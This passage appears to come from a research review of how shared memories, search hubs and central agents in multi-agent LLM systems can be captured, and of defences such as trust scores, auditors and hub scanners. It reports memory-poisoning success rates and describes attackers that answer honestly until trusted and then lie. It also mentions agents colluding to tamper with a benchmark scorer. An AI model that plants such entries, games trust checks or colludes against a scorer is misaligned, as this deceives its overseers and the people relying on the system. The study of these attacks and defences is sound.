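This advantage shrinks when queries and items are of the same kind. In a test that used bird photographs to search for other bird photographs, crafted images came first for only 4 to 20 per cent of queries, depending on the embedding model. In the most resistant case, the crafted hub's count was 1.9 times that of the strongest natural hub. Agents mostly use text to search for text, so the 21,136 figure may overstate how large a hub could become in their memories.

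The number of results an agent reads matters too. Adding the crafted image cut the share of captions for which the right image came first from 48.4 to 10.9 per cent, so an agent that reads only the first result would usually miss the right image. But the right image was still in the top ten for 79.8 per cent of captions, down from 81.0 per cent, so an agent that reads ten results would usually still see it, along with one bad item.

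A crafted hub can also target a single subject. Images made for groups of related captions ranked first for every caption in their group and for 8.6 per cent of other captions. Such a hub is retrieved for fewer queries overall, so counting retrievals across all queries may not reveal it.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that runs many sample queries and flags items retrieved far more often than the median. It also checks whether queries on unrelated subjects return the same item. The scanner found 90 per cent of the crafted hubs when allowed to flag 0.2 per cent of items, and all of them at 0.4 per cent. In a store of a million passages, 0.2 per cent would be 2,000 items to check. Counting retrievals separately within each subject found the targeted hubs that the overall count had missed.

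According to Habler and colleagues, an ordinary document appears for 2 to 5 per cent of queries and a hub for 20 to 50 per cent or more. But the ordinary rate must depend on the size of the store. If a tool returns ten items per query, the average item appears for 1 per cent of queries in a store of 1,000 and for 0.001 per cent in a store of a million.

### From a written entry to a changed action

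A shared memory carries a further risk because the agents that read it can also write to it. An agent reads something, such as an email, and writes an entry about it. The memory keeps the entry as it is, shortens it or merges it with others. The entry affects behaviour only if a later search returns it and the agent that reads it acts on it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways untrusted input can enter an agent's memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, summarise a long session, or turn a finished task into a procedure for later use. According to the paper, current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. The agent can therefore later mistake a line from a stranger's email for its own knowledge.

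Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful entry into an agent's memory. Most of the 2026 benchmarks study a single agent's own memory. Dash and colleagues test two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and exclude stores that several users share. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests ten language models on 1,227 cases. The planted entry arrives through a user, a tool or a message from another agent, and a later task is designed to make the agent recall it.

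*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) plants one instruction in a tool's output and then follows the agent through a series of ordinary tasks. It runs 155 of these series, covering office work, travel, banking and messaging, on five memory systems. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), one agent keeps a store across many users' sessions and is the only agent that reads it. The 15 scenarios come from company knowledge bases.

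In two experiments, several agents read from the same store of information. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs teams of six agents for six rounds, using four language models. A separate reader then answers questions from the store alone. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents exchange messages, keep private memories and search a shared simulated web, where they can also publish articles. A few agents have instructions to promote one of 540 fabricated claims.

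The table gives each study's main result without any defence.

| Study | Who reads the store | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | One agent | Attempts that put the attacker's instruction into memory | 50.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | One agent | Test tasks with the attacker's intended answer | 62.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | One agent | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the planted instruction | 7.8–21.0% |
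| Sharma | One agent serving many users | Target questions with the attacker's false answer | 93–100% |
| Li and colleagues | Six agents and a separate reader | Answers that repeat a false entry nothing else contradicts | 97–99% |
| Yu and colleagues | All agents, through a shared web | Ordinary agents that accept the false claim | Up to 96.0% |

These figures are not directly comparable because they measure different steps. Gao and colleagues designed each test task to bring up the planted entry, while many of the tasks in Yang and colleagues' series were barely related to that entry. Sharma's main tests began with the false entry already in the store. When the agent had to write the entry itself, the success rate was 65.3 per cent.

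The table also cannot show whether sharing a store makes each reader more likely to follow an entry. A fair test would put the same entry in a private memory and in a shared one. Sharing certainly means that more agents read the entry. If an agent acts on one in five readings, an entry that a hundred agents each read once would affect about twenty of them.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, every agent could search the shared web, regardless of its position in the message network. The network's shape affected how fast claims spread, but how far they spread varied with their plausibility and subject, and with the group's size and composition. We would expect this if a shared source lets every agent find a claim without receiving it through the network.

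Acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Each article then functioned as a stubborn agent. Ordinary agents that accepted a claim also published articles supporting it, but acceptance stayed high even when the researchers prevented this.

Copies cause a related problem in shared memory. When an agent reads an entry and restates it in its own words, it adds a second entry, and later readers may take the two as independent evidence. Li and colleagues log every write and retrieval, but the log records which earlier entry an agent is restating only if the agent declares it.

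Shared memory can cause harm without an attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies an assistant that keeps several users' login details in one memory and sometimes acts in the wrong person's account. In 29 runs, the assistant passed the official task-completion check while using another user's credentials.

Ordinary files can serve the same purpose as a dedicated memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with agents whose system prompts gave them harmful goals. When the researchers switched off the dedicated memory, some agents passed these goals on through shared files.

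### Often retrieved, less often followed

As noted in the first section, a document's weight has to represent both how often an agent retrieves it and how much the agent believes it. Yang and colleagues measured something close to each. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Luna with a planted instruction they had not tuned for effectiveness.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which a search returned the instruction | Share of those in which the agent carried it out | Share of all later tasks |
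|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. When the agent retrieved the instruction, it carried it out a little under a quarter of the time in four of the five systems. These four therefore differ in the last column mostly because their agents retrieved the instruction at different rates.

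The content of an entry can matter more than how often it is retrieved. When Yang and colleagues tuned the wording for each memory system, the retrieval rate in Letta rose only from 65 to 72 per cent, but when the entry was retrieved, the share of tasks in which the agent carried out the instruction rose from 24 to 64 per cent.

Agents were also less likely to carry out a retrieved instruction when their current task belonged to a different area of work. A hub that comes up for unrelated queries may therefore have less effect per reading than a document that fits the question. Zhang and colleagues measured how often their crafted images were retrieved, so their results don't show how a language model would have responded to them.

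Older entries compete with a planted one for places in the results. Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations before the tasks began. The planted instruction then affected between 0 and 5.3 per cent of later tasks, depending on the memory system. But if tasks are independent, a 5 per cent chance of a harmful action in each task gives about a 50 per cent chance of at least one in 13 tasks. In Memora, which had the 5.3 per cent rate, the instruction affected at least one task in 45 per cent of task series.

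A correct entry in the same store also weakens a false one. Li and colleagues' reader repeated an uncontested false entry almost every time. When the team could write anything to the store, the store held a false entry in 50 to 63 per cent of all runs, depending on the model, but the reader gave a false answer in only 32 to 47 per cent. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, misuse nearly disappeared when the memory also contained the user's own login details. An anchor in a store therefore seems to have the most influence when it is its readers' only source, like the hub of a star.

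Gao and colleagues tested influence more directly by removing the planted entry from the search results and rerunning the task. When the attack used a single openly harmful entry, removing it corrected 95.7 per cent of the corrupted answers. A retrieval count does not show what the agent would have done without the entry.

### Text that contradicts what a model knows

The reader model in Li and colleagues' experiment had nothing to check the store against, because the scenarios were fictional, so it had learned nothing about them in training, and it had no other source. The rate of 97 to 99 per cent therefore applies to a reader with a susceptibility close to 1, and it could be much lower for claims that contradict what a model learned in training.

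In Gao and colleagues' cases, the agents did have better information than the planted entry. Without that entry they gave the correct answer 94.4 per cent of the time, and with it they gave the attacker's answer 62.6 per cent of the time. But the correct information came from earlier conversations, and a planted entry may be less likely to override what a model learned in training. Yu and colleagues included 135 impossible claims among their 540 and found that acceptance varied with plausibility, which suggests that prior knowledge has some effect.

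An agent can work out the right answer and still give a wrong one because of an entry in its memory. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. In an arithmetic problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent worked out on its own that the answer was 61, then doubled it and gave 122. A single case does not establish how often this happens. Researchers could measure the rate by finding questions that a model reliably answers correctly on its own, then adding a false entry about each to its store. Li and colleagues cite benchmarks of how one model resolves contradictions, but these do not involve a team that reads and writes a common store.

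### How concentrated deployed systems are

AI search tools show some of the same inequality in what they cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counts the web domains that four of these tools cited. The table's Gini index is 0 if every domain gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one domain gets them all.

| Search tool | Share of citations that go to the top 25 domains | Gini index | Share of domains with one or two citations |
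|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.6% | 0.563 | 88.4% |
| ChatGPT | 29.9% | 0.648 | 82.8% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 0.595 | 72.5% |
| Copilot | 15.6% | 0.493 | 86.9% |

Perplexity's top 25 domains have the largest share, but its Gini index is only the third highest, so the two measures can rank the same tools differently. The results also depend on which citations the researchers count. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) covers only news and finds that the top 20 sources received 67.3 per cent of the citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9 per cent from Google's and 28.5 per cent from Perplexity's. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) finds large differences between Chinese-language tools. The most concentrated, the Qwen app, drew 22,000 citations from 975 domains, an average of about 23 per domain.

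A heavily cited domain is not necessarily one anchor. The sample in *Synthetic Sources?* includes 520 Reddit pages written by many people, so someone who controls one post controls very little of what the tools cite from the site. A domain with a single owner is closer to an anchor, because the owner can change every page. Citation counts also don't measure how much each source shaped the answer.

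A false claim can reach AI assistants even when no single source dominates. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation into paid services that had published many articles online promoting a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice.

*MoltGraph* (2026) covers 11,874 agents over 30 days on Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents read one another. The top 1 per cent, about 119 agents, accounted for 29 per cent of all engagement. On one map of the links between agents, the top 1 per cent held 46 per cent of the total betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between others. Degree, the number of links an agent has, was much less concentrated, at 10 to 12 per cent, so ranking agents by degree would understate how much the platform's connections depend on a few of them.

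*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a Gini index of 0.839 for activity and finds that ten communities contained 85.1 per cent of all posts. These figures don't measure influence, which depends on whose posts get attention. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) distinguishes activity from attention and finds that a limited set of agents also receives much of the attention. Well-connected agents on Moltbook interact mainly with poorly connected ones. In the drift model of Brede and colleagues, hubs with poorly connected neighbours remain good targets for persuasion even when people drift back fairly strongly to their old opinions.

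Agents can also coordinate on a large scale. Passaro and colleagues recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scorer. This led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

None of these observations has a comparison case. We do not know what the same OpenAI agents would have done if they could not exchange messages and files, or whether a claim posted by one of Moltbook's most central agents would have spread less from an agent at the edge. *Structural Divergence* compares some features of Moltbook with what chance would produce, but it compares only the pattern of links, not the hubs' effect on other agents' views. Popular agents and widely cited sites may also hold their position because their content is better, in which case a newcomer in the same position would have less influence.

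## How capture reverses an anchor, and which protections have been tested

An anchor often gains its audience by being reliable, and may keep it after capture. Suppose the leaves of a star have a susceptibility ψ of 0.6 and start with a belief of 0.4 in the true answer. By the formula of Abedini and colleagues for a stubborn hub, they settle at

$$0.4\times 0.4+0.6\times 1=0.76 \;\text{ (honest hub)}, \qquad 0.4\times 0.4+0.6\times 0=0.16 \;\text{ (captured hub)}$$

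Without the hub, the group would have stayed at 0.4. With only two possible answers, the honest hub changes the group's answer from wrong to right, while the captured hub makes the group more confident in its wrong answer.

Whether such a hub is worth having depends on how likely it is to be honest. Let p be that probability and s the leaves' starting belief in the true answer. The hub then changes their expected belief by

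$$(1-\psi)s+\psi p-s=\psi\,(p-s)$$

In this model, the hub therefore helps on average only if its chance of being honest exceeds the leaves' starting accuracy. Susceptibility affects the size of the gain or loss but not the break-even point. This rule follows from the formula, is not a published finding, and assumes that an honest hub is always right. For leaves that start at 0.4, a hub that is honest 90 per cent of the time raises the expected belief to 0.70. For leaves that start at 0.95, the same hub lowers it to 0.92.

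A hub can raise the leaves' average belief in the right answer while making their decisions worse. Suppose the leaves start at 0.8 and the hub is honest 85 per cent of the time. Their expected belief rises to 0.83. Without the hub, every leaf would always choose the right answer, but a captured hub pulls them all down to 0.32, so they all choose wrongly 15 per cent of the time.

The rule also treats a gain and a loss of the same size as equally important. If a loss matters c times as much as a gain, the hub is worth having only when

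$$\frac{p}{1-p} > c\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With s = 0.4 and c = 10, the hub must be honest at least 87 per cent of the time. A good record may not show that it is, because an attacker can choose when to lie. A hub that answers 99 routine questions honestly and then lies about a large payment has still been honest 99 per cent of the time.

### Three anchors instead of one

Agents depend less on a single anchor if they read three. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each anchor, independently of the others. If readers follow the majority, the attacker needs at least two anchors, which happens with probability

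$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

If readers average the three anchors, one captured anchor is enough to move the result, and the attacker captures at least one 27.1 per cent of the time. The table shows the final belief of a leaf with a starting belief of 0.4 and ψ = 0.6.

| Captured anchors | Probability | Leaf's belief with averaging | Leaf's belief with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
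| One | 24.3% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Two | 2.7% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Averaging three anchors gives the same expected belief as reading one, 0.70, but with less variation. Voting raises the expected belief to 0.74. Voting also protects completely against one captured anchor, but gives no protection against two.

With one captured anchor, this leaf stays above 0.5 under either rule. A leaf that starts at 0.2 falls just short with averaging, ending at 0.48, but reaches 0.68 with voting. It would choose the wrong answer 27.1 per cent of the time with averaging and 2.8 per cent with voting. The difference is larger for quantities with no upper limit. If two anchors report a price of 10 and a captured one reports 1,000, the average is 340 but the median is 10.

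If each leaf reads all three anchors and counts the votes itself, the vote creates no new hub. But if an orchestrator counts them and announces the result, an attacker needs to capture only the orchestrator.

The figure of 2.8 per cent depends on the captures being independent, which is doubtful when the anchors are copies of one language model. Copies share their training and often their instructions, so a message that deceives one will probably deceive the others. They may also read the same poisoned document. If each anchor still has a 10 per cent chance of capture, but half of that comes from an attack that works on all three, the chance of a captured majority rises from 2.8 to about 5.8 per cent. If every successful attack works on all three, the chance is 10 per cent, and the additional anchors give no extra protection. Anchors built on different models and sources should fail together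 less often, though they can still share errors from similar training data.

### Trusted nodes in control theory

Control theorists study a related problem in which sensors or robots must agree on a number while some of them send false values. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) have each honest agent discard extreme values, up to F above its own and up to F below, then average the rest with its own. F is the largest number of attackers that any agent may have among its neighbours.

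Their guarantee depends on a property called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If the network is (2F+1)-robust, the honest agents agree on a value within the range of their starting values.

The network must be 3-robust to tolerate one attacker next to any agent. A fully connected group of six meets this condition, but a star of any size is only 1-robust. Each leaf in a star hears only the hub's value and discards it whenever it differs from the leaf's own. The rule protects the leaves from a captured hub but also prevents them from learning from an honest one.

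Another approach is to secure a few nodes so well that the others can rely on them. *Resilient Consensus Protocol in the Presence of Trusted Nodes* (Abbas, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2014) shows that the honest agents can then agree despite any number of attackers. The trusted nodes must form a connected group, and every other agent must be linked to at least one of them. In a star network, securing the hub is enough. *Improving Network Connectivity and Robustness Using Trusted Nodes with Application to Resilient Consensus* (Abbas, Laszka and Koutsoukos, 2018) adds that well-chosen trusted nodes can give a network any desired robustness without new links.

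Both results assume that trusted nodes always work correctly. They show how a secure hub protects a group from captured leaves, but they guarantee nothing once someone captures the hub. The assumption is also more likely to fail when more nodes must be trusted. In a chain of twelve agents, the ten in the middle must all be trusted. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of capture, the assumption has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, compared with 1 per cent in a star, where only the hub must be trusted. A star is therefore easier to secure, although capturing its hub affects everyone. The theorems also guarantee agreement only within the range of honest opinions, which may not include the truth.

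### Making agents more selective

A simple protection is to make ordinary agents harder to persuade, and Abedini and colleagues tested this with a captured hub. Averaged over six models and both sets of questions, the stubborn hub succeeded 80 per cent of the time against agents told to be highly agreeable and 51 per cent against those told to be moderately agreeable. (The caption to these results calls the trait stubbornness, but in the prompts the high setting means agreeable.) Making agents less agreeable needs no new component, but it also weakens honest hubs. If ψ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in the opening example, a captured hub lowers the leaves to 0.28 instead of 0.16, but an honest one raises them only to 0.58 instead of 0.76.

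Trust scores are meant to reduce the influence of only the unreliable agents. In another test by Abedini and colleagues, the system's owner asks some questions it already knows the answers to and scores each agent on the reply it gives before any discussion. The owner then writes the score next to each message the agent sends and tells listeners to give the most trusted agents the most influence.

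The researchers tried three versions. In the warm-up version, ten questions set the scores, which then stay fixed. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent correct gives 0.64. In the sparse version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner checks a random fifth of the questions during the work. The combined version uses the warm-up and then the sparse checks. The table gives the attacker's success rate, averaged over its three positions in the network. An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts lying.

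| Model | No trust scores | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up reduced the success rate of an attacker that lies from the start with every model, while the sparse checks raised it with MiniMax-M2.5. The adaptive attacker exploited the fixed scores, succeeding 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 22 per cent without scores. The combined version brought the average back to 22 per cent, so against this attacker it only undid the harm from the fixed scores.

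The scoring rule explains part of the delay. If c is 1 for a correct first answer and 0 for a wrong one, each check updates a running error e and then the score W:

$$e \leftarrow 0.8\,e+0.2\,(c-W), \qquad W \leftarrow W+0.4\,e$$

If an attacker finishes the warm-up with a perfect score and then always answers wrongly, its score is 0.92 after one check and falls below 0.5 only after four. The owner checks one question in five, so this takes about twenty questions, and the attacker could tell an important lie well before then.

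These averages include attacks from the hub and so set an upper limit on their success rate, though no separate rate is given. With Qwen3-235B, attacks from the hub succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in this setting without protection. After the warm-up, the average over the three positions was 3 per cent, so the hub's rate was at most about 11 per cent, allowing for rounding. With GPT-5 mini, the hub's rate fell from 39 per cent to at most about 8 per cent.

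That result is better than the theory predicts, because a hub's share of influence in a star does not depend on how much the leaves trust it relative to others. This probably happened because each agent was prompted to include itself in the ranking, and a leaf that ranks itself above the hub becomes less susceptible.

The owner becomes a new hub because it sets everyone's scores and holds the answers. The agents cannot read or change the table of scores, but the design offers no protection against a captured owner. The adaptive attacker's success suggests how much someone could gain by giving a dishonest agent a high score. The method also needs questions with known answers that resemble the questions an attacker cares about.

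In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) use a language model to do the scoring. After each question, the model GPT-4o mini grades the team's answer from −1 to 1, and a judge model estimates how much each agent contributed to it. An agent's credibility then changes by

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}\times(1+\eta\times\text{contribution}\times\text{grade})$$

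where η controls the speed of learning. A coordinator reads the agents' answers along with their scores and writes the final answer.

The main tests used teams of five small models, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. Giving the coordinator scores raised accuracy by 5 to 51 percentage points in all but one of the reported comparisons with the same coordinator without scores. For example, the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems rose from 65 to 75.5 per cent. The exception was a chain of Mistral models, whose accuracy on research questions fell by 7 points.

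Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a severe test, with a dishonest majority of agents, but they did not test a dishonest hub. They assume that the coordinator, which reads every answer and decides the final one, is trustworthy. The judge is a second hub, and it adds at least one more language model call per question. If the judge mistakes a persuasive wrong answer for a right one, it gives a positive grade, and the agents that contributed most to the error gain the most credibility.

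### Watching central agents and important channels

Checking every message takes a lot of computation, so some protections select which agents to check by their position in the network. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds up each agent's degree, betweenness and closeness and audits the agents with the top 30 per cent of scores. Three small models, called sentries, classify each selected agent's output as safe or unsafe. If any sentry flags it as unsafe, a panel of stronger models decides by majority vote. When an audit finds an error, the system traces it back through the messages that led to it.

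The experiments used groups of six workers, one of them malicious, and a pool of six auditors. In a star network, the attack lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 91.8 to 68.7 per cent. Auditing targeted at central agents raised it to 90.8 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for auditing random agents and 91.1 per cent for auditing everyone. In a ring, where all positions are equivalent, targeted and random audits did almost equally well. Auditing central agents first is therefore sensible in networks that have them.

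The audits added 13.9 per cent to the running time without an attacker and 25.6 per cent with one. Majority voting added 48.0 and 46.7 per cent respectively. In a star without attackers, sentries alone raised false alarms 10.9 per cent of the time, and the panel reduced this to 1.9 per cent.

This method always audits the hub of a star. However, the single result for the star doesn't separate attacks from the hub and attacks from a leaf, so it doesn't show how well the audits contain a captured hub.

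The auditors are potential hubs themselves. Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker controls less than a third of them, which means at most one in a pool of six. The system picks three sentries at random to check each audited output, so at least two are honest, and one objection is enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small models may share blind spots, so the honest sentries can still overlook the same subtle error. When a single judge colluded with the malicious worker, accuracy in the star was 59.8 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent with no protection. This comparison is rough because the unprotected figure comes from a different mix of attacks, but it suggests that a captured judge can be worse than having no judge.

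*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks the channels between agents instead of the agents. Six of its eight measures describe a channel's place in the network. The other two measure how much accuracy drops on ordinary tasks, without an attacker, when the researchers remove a channel or replace its messages with empty text. MESA gives all eight measures equal weight and needs no data from past attacks.

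In a customer-service system, 33.9 per cent of successful attacks started from the top 10 per cent of channels in this ranking. A random choice of channels covered 15.5 per cent, a ranking by network position alone covered 16.9 per cent, and a perfect ranking would have covered 39.6 per cent. What an agent does with a message was therefore a much better guide to where successful attacks start than the channel's position. This is only weak evidence against hubs as capture points, though, because three of the six network measures treat well-connected agents as safer, on the grounds that they can compare several sources.

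The researchers then added a detector that replaces a message when other evidence does not support it. When the detector monitored a fifth of the channels, choosing them with MESA prevented 32.2 per cent of attacks, compared with 14.0 per cent when they were chosen at random. About two thirds of attacks still succeeded with MESA, and the system retained 93.3 per cent of its normal performance, compared with 97.4 per cent under random choice.

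The main tests corrupted one channel at a time, which is a weaker attack than capturing a hub. In Li and colleagues' five-agent star, four of the eight channels lead out from the hub. A captured hub could corrupt all four, while a budget of a fifth of the channels would cover only two. Li and colleagues also tested attacks on several channels at once. Attacks on the two highest-ranked channels succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for two random ones, so the ranking would also be useful to an attacker. Whoever controls the detector can block or replace messages on the channels that matter most, even though the defence adds no agent that others listen to.

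### Finding captured documents and replacing failed orchestrators

The scanner by Habler and colleagues looks for documents that a search tool retrieves unusually often. It also makes small random changes to the queries, because a crafted hub tends to keep appearing when an ordinary document would drop out of the results. Operators can then delete a suspicious document, quarantine it or lower its rank. Habler and colleagues tested the scanner by planting hostile hubs in the database.

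In a test with a million web passages, the crafted hubs scored 5.8 times as high as the 99th-percentile clean passage. The scan added 0.1 per cent to operating costs, but reviewing its results may cost more, because the default setting labels the top 1 per cent of items high risk even if nobody has attacked the store.

Frequent retrieval is also a poor sign of capture when the document was already popular. If an attacker changes one sentence in a widely used company policy, the search tool will probably return it about as often as before, so the scanner might flag the policy both before and after the change, or not at all. A record of who changed each document and when would be more useful here. Agents do not read the scanner's output because it runs separately from the search tool, but anyone who controls the scanner can remove legitimate documents or leave malicious ones in place.

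An orchestrator is harder to remove, because the task may stop without it. *PANDA*, by Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), makes orchestrators replaceable. Agents form a new team for each task and can work as a star, a chain or a mesh. They regularly send each other test messages. If an agent doesn't answer, several others try to reach it, and if they also fail, the team replans the work without it. Laws and Nita-Rotaru report that the system completed every task despite faults on a set of multi-step questions. They also report that it solved tasks up to eight times as fast as the systems they compared it with.

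PANDA is designed to handle faults such as crashes, lost connections and badly formed outputs. A captured orchestrator can answer every test message on time and send well-formed but false outputs, so completing all the tasks is not evidence of protection against capture. When PANDA gives backup agents the same subtask, it accepts the first successful response and cancels the rest. This works well if the other agents have crashed, but a lying agent can get a false answer accepted by responding first. Comparing the answers would give more protection, but PANDA would have to wait for them.

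PANDA has no permanent orchestrator or central registry, which removes two obvious hubs. Agents decide whom to work with by following chains of certificates, in which one member vouches for another's identity and abilities. Each agent chooses how long a chain it will accept and whether to start from itself or a founding member. If many agents start from the same founder, its signing key becomes a new hub. A captured member can also vouch for accomplices, and others will accept them if the chain is within the limit, because a valid certificate identifies an agent without showing that it is still honest.
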